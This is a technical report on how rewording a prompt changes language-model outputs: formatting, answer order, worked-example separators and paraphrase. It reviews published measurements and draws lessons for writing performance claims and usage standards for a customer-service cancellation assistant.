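# Writing usage standards for language models whose answers change with wording

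## What changes when a prompt is reworded, and what a usage standard must state

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. The prompt is all the text it receives in one request, including the instructions of the company that runs the service and the words of the person using it. Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which the model's answers, or a score computed from them, change when someone rewrites the prompt without changing what it asks for. A usage standard is a document stating under what conditions people may use a system, what performance they can expect there and how to check it, so it must account for any effect that wording has on performance.

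Suppose a company that sells subscriptions puts an assistant in its customer chat and lets it look up accounts and cancel them. One customer types "I want to cancel my subscription", and another types "please end my plan". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to illustrate a weakness of AI agents, which are systems where a language model takes actions through software tools. An assistant that handles the first request reliably but fails on the second is unfit for real traffic, because customers phrase things as they please. The assistant can word its replies differently, but it should cancel both subscriptions and give each customer a correct confirmation.

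### From prompt to answer

Before a language model processes a prompt, software cuts it into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and replaces each with a number. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters per token, or 75 words per 100 tokens. Spaces and capitals can change the encoding of what a customer would call the same word. For example, "red", "Red" and "red" with a leading space can all have different encodings. In the tokenizer of GPT-2, an old model, "The" is token 464 and "the" with a leading space is token 262, according to the programmer Willison.

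Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, describe how a model turns these tokens into an answer. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about its position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, where each position takes in information from earlier ones. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete.

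Picking usually involves chance, and temperature is the setting that governs how much. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature (T) of 1, they have probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at T = 2. Raschka explains that temperature changes the ratios between the tokens' probabilities but leaves every token eligible. At "temperature zero", the limiting case, the software always takes the most likely token.

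A usage standard needs to specify more than temperature zero. That setting removes deliberate randomness from the answer to one prompt, but a reworded prompt has its own probabilities and possibly a different likeliest token. Repeated answers to the same prompt can also still differ. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, lists the batching of requests on the provider's machines as one cause. Rabanser and colleagues add rounding in computer arithmetic, where the order of operations can change the last digits of a result.

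Some current models don't let a standard prescribe a temperature. Claude Opus 5, developed by Anthropic, returns an error when a request sets temperature to anything but its default. OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and reasoning can't be turned off on GPT-6 Astra. A model that reasons generates intermediate tokens, mostly hidden from the user, before it answers. Operators control how much it reasons through an "effort" setting, whose default can change between versions. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that omits the setting runs at medium effort on that model, whereas it ran at high effort on Claude Opus 5. A standard that relies on the default would therefore cover a different system after the upgrade.

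### Why one meaning can give two answers

Two prompts with the same meaning are different sequences of numbers, so the model starts from different places. It could still arrive at the same answer if its layers drew the two together on the way. Liu and Chu examined whether they do. Call the vectors for the two prompts h₀ and h₁, and let π(y) be the probability the model gives to some next token y. For prompts that lie close together, calculus gives approximately

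|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

The left side is the change in the token's log probability when the wording changes. On the right, the gradient term measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the vector, and the other term is the distance between the two prompts inside the model. If that distance shrank towards zero, the token's probabilities under the two prompts would have to converge.

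Liu and Chu trained an image classifier that pulled pictures of the same class together through most of its layers, but the language models they tested moved prompts with the same meaning further apart. They combined 12 templates of equivalent meaning with 500 questions from each of several datasets. In the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on one set of science questions, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient fell across those layers, but the product of distance and gradient still rose.

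This is a limited explanation. A high upper bound on the difference allows a large difference but doesn't cause one, and the approximation assumes nearby prompts, which is hard to reconcile with a distance that keeps growing. Liu and Chu also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer and saw sensitivity fall. That is better evidence, although making the internal states coincide would almost certainly bring the outputs closer anyway. None of the language models had more than about four billion parameters, and several were years old. The modest conclusion for a company's assistant is that nothing in the mechanism guarantees equal treatment of equivalent prompts, so somebody has to measure whether they get it.

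### Formatting, order and paraphrase

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. The template is the fixed part of the prompt into which the evaluator inserts each item, for instance "Customer message: … Which action should follow?" A run is one execution of one item under one wording; the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it a trial. Accuracy is the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items, in the usual sense that NIST, the US standards agency, describes.

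In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, an item is a whole conversation with a simulated customer rather than a single question. The agent may issue a refund, change a booking or process a cancellation. They ran every task five times because a single run can mislead. They mention a chatbot that New York City launched for businesses in 2024, which gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question.

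Rewordings that keep a prompt's meaning fall into three groups. Formatting changes alter separators, capitals or spacing, as when the operator writes "ACTION - cancel" instead of "Action: cancel". Order changes rearrange the answer options or worked examples in the prompt, as when "cancel, pause, refund" becomes "refund, pause, cancel". Paraphrases use different words, such as "please end my plan" instead of "I want to cancel my subscription".

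*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) also separates formatting from paraphrase, and cites earlier work that found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reviews similar findings for the order and labels of answer options, which can also change which model scores higher. These categories overlap a little. The second paper's experiments include moving parts of a sentence, so that "please end my plan today" might become "today, please end my plan". This changes the order, but it belongs with paraphrases in a standard because customers produce both in the same way.

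### The operator's words and the customer's words

Who writes the text matters more to a standard than the linguistic type of the change. Anthropic distinguishes the operators who build products on its models from the end users of those products. The subscription company is an operator, and it writes the standing instructions that precede every conversation, the list of permitted actions and the template that wraps each customer message. A standard can prescribe the exact wording and spacing of all three, but not what customers type, unless the company replaces the text box with buttons.

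A company can therefore settle the template's formatting and the order of the action list once and test them as they stand. They stay settled only until someone edits them. Anthropic, for example, starts every conversation in its own Claude apps with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions of this kind, and revises it periodically. Paraphrase is harder to control because customers will keep phrasing their messages in new ways, with stray capitals and missing punctuation, even if the company never changes its own wording.

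The operator's instructions also affect how the model responds to a customer's wording. Taken literally, "I want to cancel my subscription" states a wish, while "please end my plan" is a request. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification when the user's intent is unclear, and offers operators a line telling the model to treat phrases such as "can you..." and "I want to..." as instructions to act. Adding that line to the cancellation assistant might make it handle the two phrasings more alike, but it might also make the assistant too quick to cancel for a customer who only wanted to ask about the terms. A company that tests customer phrasings under one set of instructions therefore learns rather little about how the assistant will handle them under another.

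### The form of a performance claim

Deployment guidance is nonbinding advice to the operator. OpenAI's suggested line is an example, and OpenAI tells operators to evaluate such prompts with their own model and workload. Guidance can also address evaluators. The draft that NIST presented in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 sets out voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting benchmark tests. A usage standard goes further by defining what counts as good enough and under which conditions. A certificate is an assessor's statement that a particular system met a particular standard when tested.

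In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that companies consider requiring customer-facing bots to meet reliability thresholds before leaving the test environment, much as aviation requires certification before service. The comparison is useful because aviation targets can be precise. One they cite, a single catastrophic error per billion flight hours, specifies an event, a rate and a unit of exposure, which few statements about chat assistants do.

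Guidance, standards and certificates must all rest on a claim of the same form: under conditions C, the system does X at least this often. For the cancellation assistant, X might be "checks the customer's identity, cancels the right subscription and confirms the end date". The required frequency might be 95%, an illustrative figure. C would specify the model version, the operator's instructions, the effort setting, the tools and the language of the conversation. These boundaries should be set out in an operating envelope, the stated set of inputs, settings and conditions within which the claim is meant to hold.

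Suppose the assistant succeeds in 98% of conversations that open with "I want to cancel my subscription" and in 80% of those that open with "please end my plan". It meets the 95% requirement if C fixes the opening message as "I want to cancel my subscription", but the claim then covers only customers who use those words. If C means the company's actual customers, and nine in ten use the first phrasing while the rest use the second, the assistant also passes, with an average of 96.2%. If the claim has to hold for each phrasing separately, the assistant fails because its success rate on the second is 15 points too low.

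The average can also drop without any change to the assistant. If the company renames its subscriptions "plans" on its website, more customers will write "plan", and at a split of six to four the average falls to 90.8%. So a claim that leaves wording out of C is incomplete, and an evaluator could defend either verdict on the same assistant.

NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on one fixed benchmark from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. A single reported score does not separate the two. A company's promise to its customers nearly always concerns the larger population. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accordingly advises that tests of a customer-facing application approximate real use in prompt format, interaction style and task complexity. For the cancellation assistant, that means testing with messages like those customers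 write, including badly worded ones.

Some customers choose their words to make the assistant misbehave, for example by posing as a manager to get a refund that company policy forbids. Deliberate attacks call for a different sort of claim. A company can estimate from its records how often ordinary phrasings occur, so a claim of "at least this often" has a definite meaning. An attacker, however, looks for the wording that fails and can then send it every time. Rabanser and colleagues reword instructions only in ways that occur naturally and leave out worst-case threats, and the International Network also excludes adversarial testing from its guide. From here on, this report likewise considers only customers who make ordinary requests, such as cancelling, in their own words.

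## What tests of formatting and answer order have found

Changes of format and order suit experiments because a program can make thousands of them without changing the wording. Most experiments use classification or multiple-choice tasks, where each item has one right answer. The prompt often includes worked examples, which are items with their answers filled in, before the item the model has to solve. Researchers call a prompt with one example "one-shot", a prompt with five examples "five-shot", and both kinds "few-shot". The largest recorded effects come from models released in 2023 and 2024. In later tests, answer order affected the strongest models much less, but most of the evidence on formatting still comes from older models.

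### A search through equivalent formats

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) reported the gap of 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats. Their program, FormatSpread, generates many formats for one task and searches for the best and the worst. It builds them from parts using a set of rules called a grammar. The basic part is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other rules join fields with a line break, a comma or another connector, and number list entries as A, B, C or i, ii, iii, with or without brackets.

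Two formats count as equivalent if they follow the same rules with the same descriptors, so they can differ only in punctuation, spacing, capitals and numbering. For the cancellation assistant's template, the grammar would allow "MESSAGE - … ACTION - …" in place of "Message: … Action: …", but not "Request" in place of "Message".

The result is the spread, the accuracy of the best format minus the accuracy of the worst. Finding it by brute force is expensive, since 320 formats on 1,000 items take 320,000 requests. FormatSpread treats the search as a bandit problem, so called after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide which to play next. For each format i the program counts the Nᵢ items tried so far and the Sᵢ correct answers among them. Before each batch of items it draws a random number for every format,

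θᵢ ~ Beta(α + Sᵢ, β + Nᵢ − Sᵢ),

where α and β encode a starting guess, and gives the batch to the format with the highest draw. Formats with a good record tend to draw high. Formats with few trials draw erratically, so they keep getting chances. Half the budget goes to finding the best format this way, and the other half to finding the worst by picking the lowest draws. With 51,200 requests the method came within one point of the true spread, whereas dividing the requests evenly came within four.

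Sclar and colleagues ran 53 tasks on several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models and on GPT-3.5, with one or five worked examples in the prompt. The 76-point spread came from LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, and is an extreme case. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples.

In a larger search over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. For LLaMA-2-70B with one example, the median was 17 and the maximum almost 88. These figures can't be used to rank the two models, because Sclar and colleagues could not see GPT-3.5's full probabilities and had to score it differently.

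Some of the changes behind these gaps were tiny. On a task about types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. With the colons, the model did worse than random guessing among the four labels, which would score around 25%. The colons seem to have pushed it steadily towards wrong labels rather than just making it unsure.

Which format worked better also depended on the model. When one format beat another on one model, the same order held on a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, it trailed by at least two points in another about 14% of the time. A standard therefore can't assume that prescribing one format for all models will favour none of them.

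### Plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, changed the whole layout of the prompt. They put the same instructions, examples and question into plain text, Markdown (which marks headings with hash signs), JSON (which uses quotation marks and braces) and YAML (which uses indented lines of names and values). They tested two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

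On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, one GPT-3.5 version scored 59.7% with prompts formatted in JSON and 50.0% with Markdown. A GPT-4 version did better with Markdown, scoring 81.2% against 73.9% with JSON. Jia He and colleagues concluded that larger models are less affected by format, and GPT-4 did give the same answer across formats more often than GPT-3.5.

However, GPT-4 also had the worst drop in the study. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the version named GPT-4-32k scored 76.2% with plain text prompts but 22.0% with JSON. The newer GPT-4 version lost less than four points between its best and worst formats on the same tasks. GPT-4-32k's drop could partly be a scoring problem, if the test program failed to read usable code. Even so, the statement "GPT-4 is robust to prompt format" would have been accurate for the newer version but not for GPT-4-32k.

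Operators can also demand a format for the reply, such as JSON that the billing software can read. The literature review in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites one measurement in which strictly enforcing a format lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points. It also cites a 2026 benchmark by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, who found that most closed models (those not released for download) lose little or no accuracy. This recent evidence is fairly reassuring for closed models, but it doesn't show how the layout of the text a model reads affects its answers.

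### Moving the answer options

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka described one of the best-known early experiments on answer order in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. They reordered the options and recorded performance losses of 13% to 75%, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values. They conjectured that order matters when a model is unsure which of its top choices is right and also favours certain positions. GPT-4's answer probabilities supported the part about uncertainty.

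In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng and colleagues moved all the correct answers to each letter in turn and compared the model's accuracy between letters. A model that chose answers only by their content would score the same whichever letter was correct.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an example that shows the effect in full. The question is which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the right answer is heat. They rotated the four options one place at a time, so that each option appeared once at each letter, and gave every version to Phi-3-mini, a small open model.

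| Version | A | B | C | D | Letter chosen | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | heat | light | solar | electrical | A | heat (right) |
| Moved by one | electrical | heat | light | solar | A | electrical |
| Moved by two | solar | electrical | heat | light | A | solar |
| Moved by three | light | solar | electrical | heat | A | light |

The model chose A every time and so gave four different answers. A model that chose by content would have picked A, B, C and D in turn. A benchmark that uses only the original order would count the item as correct, although the model was right in only one of the four versions. The model had some information about the right answer, since it gave "heat" between 32% and 44% of the probability in the versions it got wrong. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and four orders are enough to give each option each letter once. Other orders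 may change the answer on items where these four do not, so the share of items whose answer changes across the four is a lower limit for all 24.

Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models this way on 12 benchmarks. For items with at least three options, moving every right answer from the least to the most favourable letter changed accuracy by 16.7 points on average. As the options moved, 15.4% of model pairs swapped places in the ranking. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and many were from 2024 or earlier.

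A count of how often the model picks each letter is a poor substitute for this procedure. Call an item flipping if the chosen option changes between versions, and let F be the flip rate, the share of such items. A stable item puts exactly one answer on each letter over the full set of versions, so only flipping items can make the counts uneven. For K options, Ok and colleagues' decomposition gives

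f(r) − 1/K = F · (g(r) − 1/K),

where f(r) is the share of all answers that land on letter r, and g(r) is the same share among flipping items only.

Suppose 32.5% of a model's answers are A, when an even split would be 25%. The model could be flipping on 10% of items and choosing A every time on those, or flipping on 40% of items and choosing A on about 44% of those. The share of A answers is the same, but in the second case four times as many items depend on the order.

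### Letter or position

In most multiple-choice prompts, each letter has a fixed position, so a lean towards A may be a lean towards the first option. *PageRecall*, a question-answering study from 2026, reports a system that chose D on 22 of 50 questions, although the right answers were spread almost evenly. Because D was also the last option, results from one ordering could not show whether the system favoured the letter or the position.

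Moving the texts between the slots, as in the radiator example, also fails to show whether the model favors the letter D or the bottom position, because D stays at the bottom. An experimenter has to separate the letters from the positions, for instance by labeling the list D, C, B, A from top to bottom. The model was following the letter if its choices then move to the top, and the position if they stay at the bottom.

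Zheng and colleagues found that an option's letter mattered more than its position, though position also had effects that varied by model and task. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that when models write multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where they put the right answer varies by model family, but without letters they put it first more often. This is only indirect evidence, because writing questions is a different task from answering them, but it suggests that deleting the letters may replace one bias with another.

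The cancellation assistant probably sees its actions by name, as "cancel", "pause" and "refund", without letters. If so, the letter effect can't arise, and figures from lettered tests probably overstate the risk. The assistant may still favour whichever action comes first, which needs a separate test.

### Worked examples: their order and what separates them

An operator may put five sample conversations into the assistant's instructions to show how it should respond, and those five can be arranged in 120 orders. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2022 paper by Lu and colleagues, which found that reordering the examples was enough to cause large swings in accuracy and that a good order for one model often failed on another. Su and colleagues also cite Bertsch and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models became much less sensitive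 to order when the prompt held hundreds of examples, but an operator with only five can't rely on that result.

Su and colleagues varied only the character between the examples. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, the comma, the hash sign and the question mark. The table shows the difference in accuracy points between the best and worst characters for four open models. ARC-challenge consists of science questions and CommonsenseQA of everyday ones.

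| Model | MMLU | ARC-challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

The effect depends heavily on the benchmark. Qwen 2.5 looks fragile on MMLU and stable on ARC-challenge, so a result on one task is weak evidence about another. Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are just as brittle, but their figures are mixed. The 70-billion-parameter Llama varied slightly less than the small one on two benchmarks and clearly more on the third.

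The separator between examples also changed how models ranked. On MMLU, Gemma 2 beat Qwen 2.5 by 54.0% to 52.5% with a line break, but Qwen 2.5 won by 65.0% to 60.2% with an exclamation mark.

Su and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, which scored 78.6% on MMLU when the examples were separated with "@" and 33.0% with "?", a gap of 45.6 points from changing one character. Few operators would separate their examples with a question mark, and without it the gap shrinks to 29.7 points, or to 17.6 if the colon is excluded too. Scoring may account for some of the gap, because the standard filter for extracting answers misread GPT-4o's and the researchers had to write their own. Even a gap of 17.6 points would be far too large for a promise about customer service.

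A separator may matter because a clear boundary makes it easier for the model to find the relevant example. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to find a word in a list of examples and return the value next to it. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Its attention score for the right entry, a measure of how strongly it draws on that entry, was 25% higher with a line break than with a space.

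### Answer order in recent models

Many models can give different answers to the same prompt, so when an answer changes after the options are reordered, the order may not be the cause. Ok and colleagues accounted for this in a test of three OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions. They compared two requests with the same option order against two requests with different orders, and required the models to reply with a single letter.

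| Model | Answers that changed when the same order was repeated | Answers that changed in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only one of the three models for which reordering the answers changed more responses than repeating the request by a margin that chance would not easily explain. None of the three detectably favoured a particular letter. Over all four orders, GPT-6 Luna changed its answer at least once on 34% of questions. Without the repeated requests for comparison, a reader could easily have attributed all of those changes to the order.

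Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, before and after shuffling the five answer options once. No model's accuracy changed significantly. GPT-5's went from 98.8% to 98.7%, and shuffling changed whether it was right on only five questions. Two small models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 switched between right and wrong on 25% and 30% of the questions, although their total accuracy barely changed.

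Ku attributes this to chance, since about as many answers became right as became wrong. That balance is weak evidence, because a random shuffle moves right answers towards a favoured letter about as often as away from it. Gains and losses would therefore cancel even if the model strongly favoured one letter. Two other results are better evidence for Ku's explanation. Neither small model significantly favoured particular letters, and when Ku asked each question five times, the models gave the same answer every time on only 35% and 45% of questions. Much of the switching would therefore probably have occurred without shuffling.

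The large models were also stable partly because the test was easy for them. GPT-5 missed only about a dozen questions in either order, which left little room for change. Ok and colleagues found that the more accurate of their open models flipped less often (a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate), and that flips were concentrated on items where the two leading options had similar probabilities. A model that is stable on easy questions may still be sensitive to order when two answers are almost equally plausible.

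Opinion and judgement tasks provide such cases. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten responses to cultural dilemmas, each linked to a region of the world. The position effect was negligible by the benchmark's statistical measure, but when the models chose some regions' responses, those responses were listed first over 15% of the time, compared with 10% for an even spread. Customer messages can be ambiguous in the same way. Both "pause" and "cancel" are plausible for "I can't afford this right now", so a test of the action list should include messages like it.

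### Where the older figures still apply

In two of the three closed models that Ok and colleagues tested, reordering the options now changes answers about as much as repeating the same question does. In the strongest reasoning models Ku tested, it affects only a handful of questions. The effect persists in small and older open models, which matters to a company that runs one on its own machines to save money or keep customer data in-house.

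The effect of formatting on newer models is harder to judge, because neither Ku nor Ok and colleagues changed separators, capitals or layout. Their results therefore don't show that the effects Sclar, He and Su measured in models from 2024 or earlier have gone away. The most recent evidence comes from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which compares open model families such as Llama, Qwen and Olmo on ARC. Sensitivity was lower in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions, and it dropped sharply when the prompt included a single worked example. It was higher in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. These trends favour newer models on the whole, but they don't show how sensitive any current commercial model is, so a company that wants to claim its assistant is insensitive to layout will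 have to measure that itself.

The findings on example order are older still, and both Lu's and Bertsch's experiments predate reasoning models. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that later models may not need carefully built examples, though they can still react to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools. An operator that includes examples should not assume that their order no longer matters.

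A company that controls its template doesn't need to test hundreds of formats. Sclar and colleagues accept that someone building a system may choose one format that works well enough and keep it. The score then applies only to that format, and even removing a colon requires a new test.

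## What tests of paraphrase have found

Some paraphrase experiments reword the instruction that every test item shares, which corresponds to the company's text. Others reword the items, which correspond to the customers' messages. Either kind of rewording can lower a system's score, or change what the system does without changing its score.

### One instruction in hundreds of wordings

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, in about 6.5 million runs. Some tasks were simple word puzzles, such as writing a word without a given letter. The rest came from BIG-bench, a large collection of reasoning and knowledge tasks. For 25 tasks, GPT-3.5 rewrote the instruction, and a member of the team removed versions that were incoherent or missed the point. That left an average of 240 wordings for each word puzzle and 175 for each of the other tasks. For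 the remaining 14 tasks, the team used 7 to 12 wordings that people had written after the models were trained, so the models could not have memorised them. Scores varied with the wording to a similar degree in both sets of tasks.

Changing a single word sometimes moved accuracy by tens of points. The pairs below, all from the puzzle about avoiding a letter, are among the most striking.

| Change in the instruction | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
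|---|---|---|---|
| "excludes" to "lacks" | Flan-T5-large | 54% | 12% |
| "excludes" to "lacks" | Flan-T5-XL | 19% | 81% |
| "contain" to "have" | Falcon-7B | 81% | 19% |
| "word" to "term" | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 81% | 42% |

The same edit lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points and raised the score of Flan-T5-XL, a larger version of the same model, by 46 points. These are averages over the instructions where the edit applied.

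If models react to an edit in opposite ways, their ranking depends on the wording. Mizrahi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, a statistic for how far several judges agree on a ranking. Here the judges are the m wordings, and each one ranks n models by accuracy. If Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model i receives and R̄ is the average of those sums,

W = 12 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)).

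Suppose two wordings rank three models. If both give the same order, the models' rank sums are 2, 4 and 6, and Kendall's W is 1. If the second wording swaps the two weaker models, the sums are 2, 5 and 5, and W falls to 0.75. If it reverses the whole order, all three sums are 4 and W is 0.

W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten word puzzles and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the 15 harder BIG-bench tasks. Only two of the BIG-bench tasks passed 0.85, the threshold for strong agreement. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two wordings ranked most pairs of models in opposite orders. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another.

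Some opposed pairs are to be expected. Two hundred wordings make almost 20,000 pairs, and a search through that many will turn up some extreme ones, particularly among models with similar scores. W is the fairer summary because it uses all the wordings at once, but it was still low on the word puzzles.

In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, the benchmark's original instruction scored above the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For davinci, the oldest of the four, the advantage averaged 21 points. A score obtained with the published wording may therefore overstate how well a model will do when the instruction is worded differently. All 20 models are now several generations old, so these results don't show how large the effects are in current models.

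### Synonyms and sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić and colleagues rewrote the test items instead of the instruction, and made synonym and structural changes separately. For the synonym version, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words and kept the sentence structure. For the structural version, a grammar program first identified the parts of each sentence and the changes that sentence allowed, such as from active to passive. Llama then made one of those changes without replacing any words.

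They gave the original and rewritten items to 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models ranged from a Gemma with 0.3 billion parameters to Qwen3 with 235 billion. The table shows the average drop in score and how closely the ranking of the models on the rewritten items matched their original ranking. In SQuAD, models answer with a passage from a text and get partial credit for overlapping words. AMEGA consists of open clinical questions, and a model can score up to 50 points. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite.

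| Benchmark | Points lost, synonyms | Points lost, structure | τ, synonyms | τ, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 3.4 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Synonyms hurt performance more than structural changes did on all three benchmarks, but the gap was wide only on MMLU. One of the published examples may explain why. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right answer is "Hierarchy of needs", which the synonym version changes to "Ladder of necessities". Because the original answer is the name of Maslow's theory, a student who had learned it might hesitate over the new version too. On SQuAD, where the researchers told Llama not to change the answer in the text, synonyms hurt performance only slightly more than structural changes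 did.

The same problem makes the results on model size hard to interpret. On MMLU, synonyms lowered the scores of larger models more (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss), but this is weak evidence that scale makes models fragile. The smallest Gemma answered only 13% of the original questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose. A larger model is also more likely to know "Hierarchy of needs" by name. On SQuAD and AMEGA, the larger models lost less.

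The rankings changed far less than in the experiment by Mizrahi and colleagues. With 23 models, a τ of 0.87 means that about 16 of the 253 pairs of models changed order, and a τ of 0.98 means that only two or three did. Some models still moved several places. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th with synonyms, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th with structural changes.

Part of the difference probably comes from what the researchers reworded. If the word "lacks" in a shared instruction makes a model perform badly, it does so on every item. When each of thousands of items has its own rewording, the helpful and harmful changes mostly average out. An operator faces both situations, because an unfortunate phrase in the cancellation assistant's standing instructions could affect every conversation, while an odd phrase from a customer affects only one.

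*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) gives another reason for caution about synonyms. It altered students' answers in several ways before a model marked them. Swapping in synonyms reduced the reliability of the marks most, while paraphrasing had a negligible or slightly positive effect. In some cases, the swap had changed the answer's meaning or broken its grammar, so a lower mark was justified. Customers rarely use unusual synonyms, so "please end my plan" is a more useful test for the cancellation assistant than "I desire to annul my subscription".

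### Yes-or-no decisions and machine-readable replies

Language models are often used to make short decisions, some of which have no answer key. For *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) wrote 200 opinion questions from several domains and five human-checked paraphrases of each. Five models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither", with deliberate randomness turned off.

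DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most stable answers, while those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B varied more with phrasing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were consistent across paraphrases but differed more often from the other models' answers, so stable answers aren't necessarily the ones other models give. Alhetelah and Ahmad attribute the differences more to alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and the design of the model's reasoning than to its size. They may be right, but the five models come from different developers and differ in too many ways to separate those causes.

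A model can classify an item correctly but return output that the next program can't read. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury had eight open models of seven or eight billion parameters sort 4,000 news items into four categories. The models had to reply in JSON with a category, a supporting quotation and three key phrases. The researchers wrote one base instruction and three paraphrases with identical requirements, and ran each version three times. The table shows how often four of the models produced JSON that a program could extract.

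| Model | Base | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.2% | 28.9% | 88.6% | 14.1% |

Qwen and Llama usually chose the same category under the base instruction and a paraphrase, often for more than 90% of items. Their failures were mostly in the format of the answer rather than the choice of category. If the cancellation assistant behaved like this, it would correctly choose to cancel but send the billing software output it couldn't process.

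The collapse also depended on the combination of model and wording. Paraphrase 3 worked well with Llama but ruined Qwen's output, and paraphrase 2 did the reverse. These are small models, and the researchers deliberately did not repair broken output. They also cut off replies at 150 tokens, which may have penalised wordings that prompted longer answers.

### Medical questions and advice

Researchers have tested paraphrase more in medicine than in most fields, because patients describe the same complaint in very different ways. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100-question samples from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Across the five models, 98% to 99% of responses were valid with the original wording, about 96% when synonyms replaced medical terms, and 93% to 95% when the structure changed.

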